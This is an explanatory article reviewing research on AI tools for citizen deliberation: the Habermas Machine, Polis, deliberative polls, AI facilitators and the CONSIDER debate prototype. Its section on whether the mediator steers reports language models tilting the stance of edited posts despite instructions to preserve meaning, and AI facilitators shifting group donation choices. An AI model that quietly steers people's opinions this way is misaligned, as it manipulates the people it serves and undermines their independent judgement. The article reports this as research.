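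*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 poll, which the lab ran with Meta. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by between 4.1 points in Brazil and 8.8 in Spain. Participants' knowledge also improved. In Germany, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (produce false statements) rose from 39.5% to 60%. On questions with a single correct answer, correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell, so people were probably filling gaps in their knowledge more than correcting mistakes.

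The discussions generally brought the opinions of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't closer together, but they widened some other differences. For example, the gap between Brazilian men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from about 7 points to 14.

The control group makes this poll more informative than most events of its kind, but the comparison is imperfect. About 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part and completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group, probably because the discussions took up a weekend. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event. The knowledge scores cover only participants, some of whom may have done better the second time because they had seen the questions before.

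Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in the 2024 poll again became more positive about AI in several countries, and said the event had exposed them to other perspectives. Fewer agreed afterwards than before that AI will make people feel less lonely, whereas in 2023 support for a similar statement about chatbots rose in all four countries. The two polls involved different countries and somewhat different technology, so neither result should be generalised to informed people everywhere.

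Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page describes an earlier experiment with a control group, in which people became more supportive of AI in public decisions after learning about specific uses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives the design of the poll on Colorado's law. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the November 2025 forum favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier uses if a person had to approve the final action. Without a control group, it is harder to know how much the discussion shaped these views.

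These polls don't test human moderation alone, because in 2023 Stanford's online platform managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude. The main results cover participants' opinions, knowledge and satisfaction, not how well they understood each other. A participant could have learned what a hallucination is and rated the event 8 out of 10 without being able to explain why someone else in the group wanted stricter rules.

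### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Software can also write the text that a group tries to agree on. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. A discussion of one question took about 15 minutes:

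1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the most successful drafts.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and each person writes a criticism of the winner.
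5. The system drafts new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the group ranks those.
6. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule favours statements that many people can accept. Suppose five people rank three statements about AI: "Pause the training of larger models", "Require independent tests before release" and "Pass no new rules". Two people rank them in that order, two rank them in the reverse order, and the fifth prefers tests, then a pause, then no new rules. The statement about tests wins, although only one person ranks it first, because it beats each of the others by three votes to two.

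Adding a near-copy of one statement does not split its supporters' votes, which matters when a model writes dozens of similar drafts.

### What the groups did with it

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a fellow participant who was given instructions and could earn a bonus for writing well. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

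The criticisms helped improve the statements. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test with 245 people, participants preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions by a version of the machine that had not seen the criticisms.

Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five split three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20, and a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to about one such switch in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

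Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their average agreement did not change. Convergence therefore seems to require more than seeing what others think. But it may not require AI, because groups moved similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, representative of the British population, for a virtual citizens' assembly in which every group discussed the same nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not change.

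The machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so a system built today should write better statements. Even with better statements, the question remains whether the procedure does what its users want.

### Agreeing to a sentence

In the invented vote on AI, all five people could endorse a final statement in favour of independent testing. The two who wanted a pause might still not know why two of the others wanted no new rules. The experiments measured how strongly people endorsed statements and whether their positions moved, but not whether they could state an opponent's reasons. People who read each other's unedited opinions may even have understood each other better, although they converged less.

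Tessler and colleagues respond to part of this concern by arguing that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it because it describes their remaining disagreement fairly. Such a statement could help opponents understand each other, but an endorsement score doesn't distinguish it from a compromise that hides the dispute.

Critics also question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* says AI should support the human and relational side of discussion, which participants who write privately to a machine largely miss out on.

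Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, recommends a measure that gives no credit for agreement alone. The Deliberative Reason Index asks people to rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, using correlations. For one pair, the index is:

1 − 2 × |similarity of considerations − similarity of policies|

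Suppose Maya and Tom agree on most policies, as they did on reporting AI accidents, but for quite different reasons. If the correlation between their policy rankings is 0.9 and the correlation between their considerations is 0.1, they score 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. If both correlations were 0.1, they would agree on much less but score 1, the maximum, because their differences over policy would match their differences over the underlying considerations.

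The index has tended to rise during successful citizens' assemblies and would be a useful addition to trials of AI mediators. But two people who have never met could also score 1, so it can't replace a paraphrase test.

Flechtner applied the index to 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. The agents were as respectful and well-reasoned as people on standard measures of discussion quality, but their index scores rose only slightly and mainly on less contested topics. Their initial views were also about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies. These results are a reason not to let AI agents stand in for missing participants, but they provide little evidence about an AI that mediates between people.

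### A live test and newer systems

No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments in full. The nearest thing to a follow-up is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Google DeepMind. In this study, 879 people in groups of three divided real donations between charities. The groups chatted for five minutes per round, usually with an AI facilitator.

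In the larger of two studies, 675 people tried two styles of AI facilitation and a round with no facilitator. Neither style increased agreement significantly, though the study was big enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than without one.

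This is strong evidence against judging a mediator by how much people like it. It is weaker evidence against the Habermas Machine, which collects private opinions, drafts many statements and lets people criticise the result. The charity groups also knew that agreeing would give their choices more weight in the final donation, so they had a reason to agree even without help.

People who haven't tried AI mediation may be less keen on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes an "AI penalty", meaning that the public views deliberation less favorably when it uses AI.

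Some newer systems change what participants have to do. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses the problem that, however fast the mediator is, people must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives, so Flechtner's findings about AI-only groups are directly relevant. *Agora* (2026) lets people practise finding consensus with AI characters based on real people's voices.

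### Polis and the statements that cross groups

Participants in Polis, an online tool that governments and civic groups have used for years, write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They don't have to agree on a text. They can't reply directly to each other, which removes the usual opportunity to quarrel.

The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It places people with similar votes near each other on a map, then divides the map into groups. Nobody has to say which political party or camp they belong to.

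Polis then looks for statements that have support in every group. A simple version of its method multiplies the rates of agreement in each group. Imagine a group of 80 people and a group of 20:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Rates multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI companies should pay for the data they use" | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| "AI companies should publish their safety tests" | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

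An ordinary poll would put the first statement on top. Polis would favour the second, because the smaller group accepts it too.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans use Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. In another exercise, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill recruited over 1,000 Americans, who cast 87,317 votes on statements about AI, roughly 150 of them prepared and 1,000 written by the participants. Privacy and surveillance came first among the topics they considered most important, followed by regulation and accountability.

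Smaller exercises can look more conclusive than they are. *Polis Deliberation Mirror* shows how 62 people voted in March 2026 on acceptable uses of AI. The leading statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94% support overall and 88% in the least supportive of three groups. But the participants cast 671 votes on 20 statements, an average of about 34 per statement, or 11 per group, so the 88% could be seven people out of eight. Few people on either side of a serious dispute about AI would probably object to that statement anyway.

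Polis helps locate a disagreement by showing opponents where they agree and which statements divide them, but it doesn't show why they disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a process based on separate statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views.

### Does the minority disappear?

A mediator that looks for wide agreement has an incentive to leave out opinions that make agreement harder. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns about premature consensus and calls for ways to represent different perspectives without reducing them to a false consensus.

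On average, the Habermas Machine's statements gave minority opinions at least as much weight as their share of the group. Tessler's team measured this by placing opinions and statements on a line between "disagree" and "agree". The average minority made up 29% of its group, and its views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after criticism. Participants' own views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

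Systems that summarise without asking for criticism do worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised sets of up to 1,000 opinions. A separate model scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by about 0.02 on a question about how AI changes lives and by up to 0.08 on one about tariffs. Opinions that software identified as unusual scored about 0.04 lower on the AI question. When the researchers split the opinions at random, the difference was at most 0.002.

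These gaps are small but consistent. Their exact sizes are uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated at only about 0.48 with human judges' ratings.

The summary study was also better able to detect the loss of unusual arguments. On a scale from "disagree" to "agree", a person who supports the majority position for an unusual reason counts as part of the majority, so the Habermas Machine could drop that reason without lowering the minority's measured weight. In discussions of AI, a rare argument may turn out to be the important one, so preserving such arguments matters as much as weighing the two sides fairly.

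Designers can give the minority more weight, but they have to choose how much. For example, four people might rate one statement 9 out of 10 and a fifth might rate it 1, for an average of 7.4, while all five rate another statement 6. A system that maximises the average picks the first statement, and one that protects the least satisfied person picks the second. Neither approach is neutral, and Tessler and colleagues discuss both.

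### Does the mediator steer?

A mediator could also push everyone in the same direction. In the charity experiment, the AI facilitators changed the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points without raising overall agreement. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so a new sample is needed to check whether the same charities gain or lose.

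Language models can shift the stance of a message even when told to preserve its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that instruction and asked them to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. The edits tended to favour particular positions, such as support for gun control and opposition to atheism.

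They also modelled what would happen if everyone on a social network used such edits. In a simple case, everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80. The first edited posts therefore read as 53. Each person's next opinion is 20% their original view and 80% the average of the posts they read. Opinions stop moving at the value of x for which:

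x = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 8)

This gives about 58.6, so a nudge of 3 points eventually moves opinion by almost 9. The model assumes that people keep adjusting to what they read and have no other sources, so it illustrates how a small bias could grow but is not evidence that this has happened.

There is some evidence on the other side. In the citizens' assembly, Tessler's team found no significant link between the lean of the machine's statements and the direction a group moved. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* compares conversations with AI models to deliberative polls. People who discussed a policy with an AI tended to shift in the same direction as poll participants on the same subject, including on questions about how AI should interact with people. The control group showed no such pattern.

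That result is reassuring if the polls are a good guide to informed opinion. It doesn't rule out a shared bias, since the model and the briefing materials could favour the same arguments. Organisers could check for steering directly by giving similar groups different AI mediators and comparing the positions they reach.

### Experts with an AI assistant

Most of these trials involved members of the public with no reputation at stake. Mellers and colleagues come closest to a test with experts. Two camps of researchers disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture, and especially about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community.

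Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and suggested experiments. The researchers refined these suggestions and ran two preregistered studies. People overestimated more when the faces also belonged to a local minority. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

This project has outcome data, but it had no comparison group of experts working without AI. The new experimental results may have persuaded people on their own, and the software may only have saved time. An experiment could also settle this dispute fairly quickly, unlike most of the disputes in the unmediated collaboration on AI risk. The first step, in which an outsider sets out both sides' claims for them to correct, may transfer best to other disputes. Other researchers have used language models to set out the claims in recorded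 debates, but they did not ask the speakers to check the result.

### Practising on an artificial opponent

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype for people who find moral disagreements on topics such as abortion, immigration and war too heated to discuss in person. The user picks a specific question and explains their view to an AI, which writes a summary for them to correct. A second AI creates an opponent with a fixed set of values and commitments, so that the opponent does not drift towards agreeing with the user. The user then argues with this opponent, and the system analyses where they agreed and differed.

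The AI opponent tries to separate disagreements about cause and effect from conflicts of values. It is not meant to win the argument or move the user towards the middle. Hohnen-Ford's team argue that a change from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale could come from fatigue or deference as easily as from reflection.

Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, and the team lists seven risks that came out of their seminar:

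- Users may come to prefer arguing with a machine to talking with people.
- They may let the system form their moral beliefs for them.
- The artificial opponents may represent only a narrow range of values.
- The tool may encourage the idea that technology can solve social problems.
- Hearing the other side may harden people's views.
- Users may treat the conversation as a contest.
- A distressing argument may harm vulnerable people.

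CONSIDER has no outcome data yet. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want to test whether it improves users' understanding of their own and opposing positions. The artificial opponent makes this harder to judge, because a user could learn to describe the model's version of the other side without understanding anyone who holds the view. A good trial would therefore ask users to paraphrase the opposing view before and after the conversation, and have people who hold that view judge the paraphrases.
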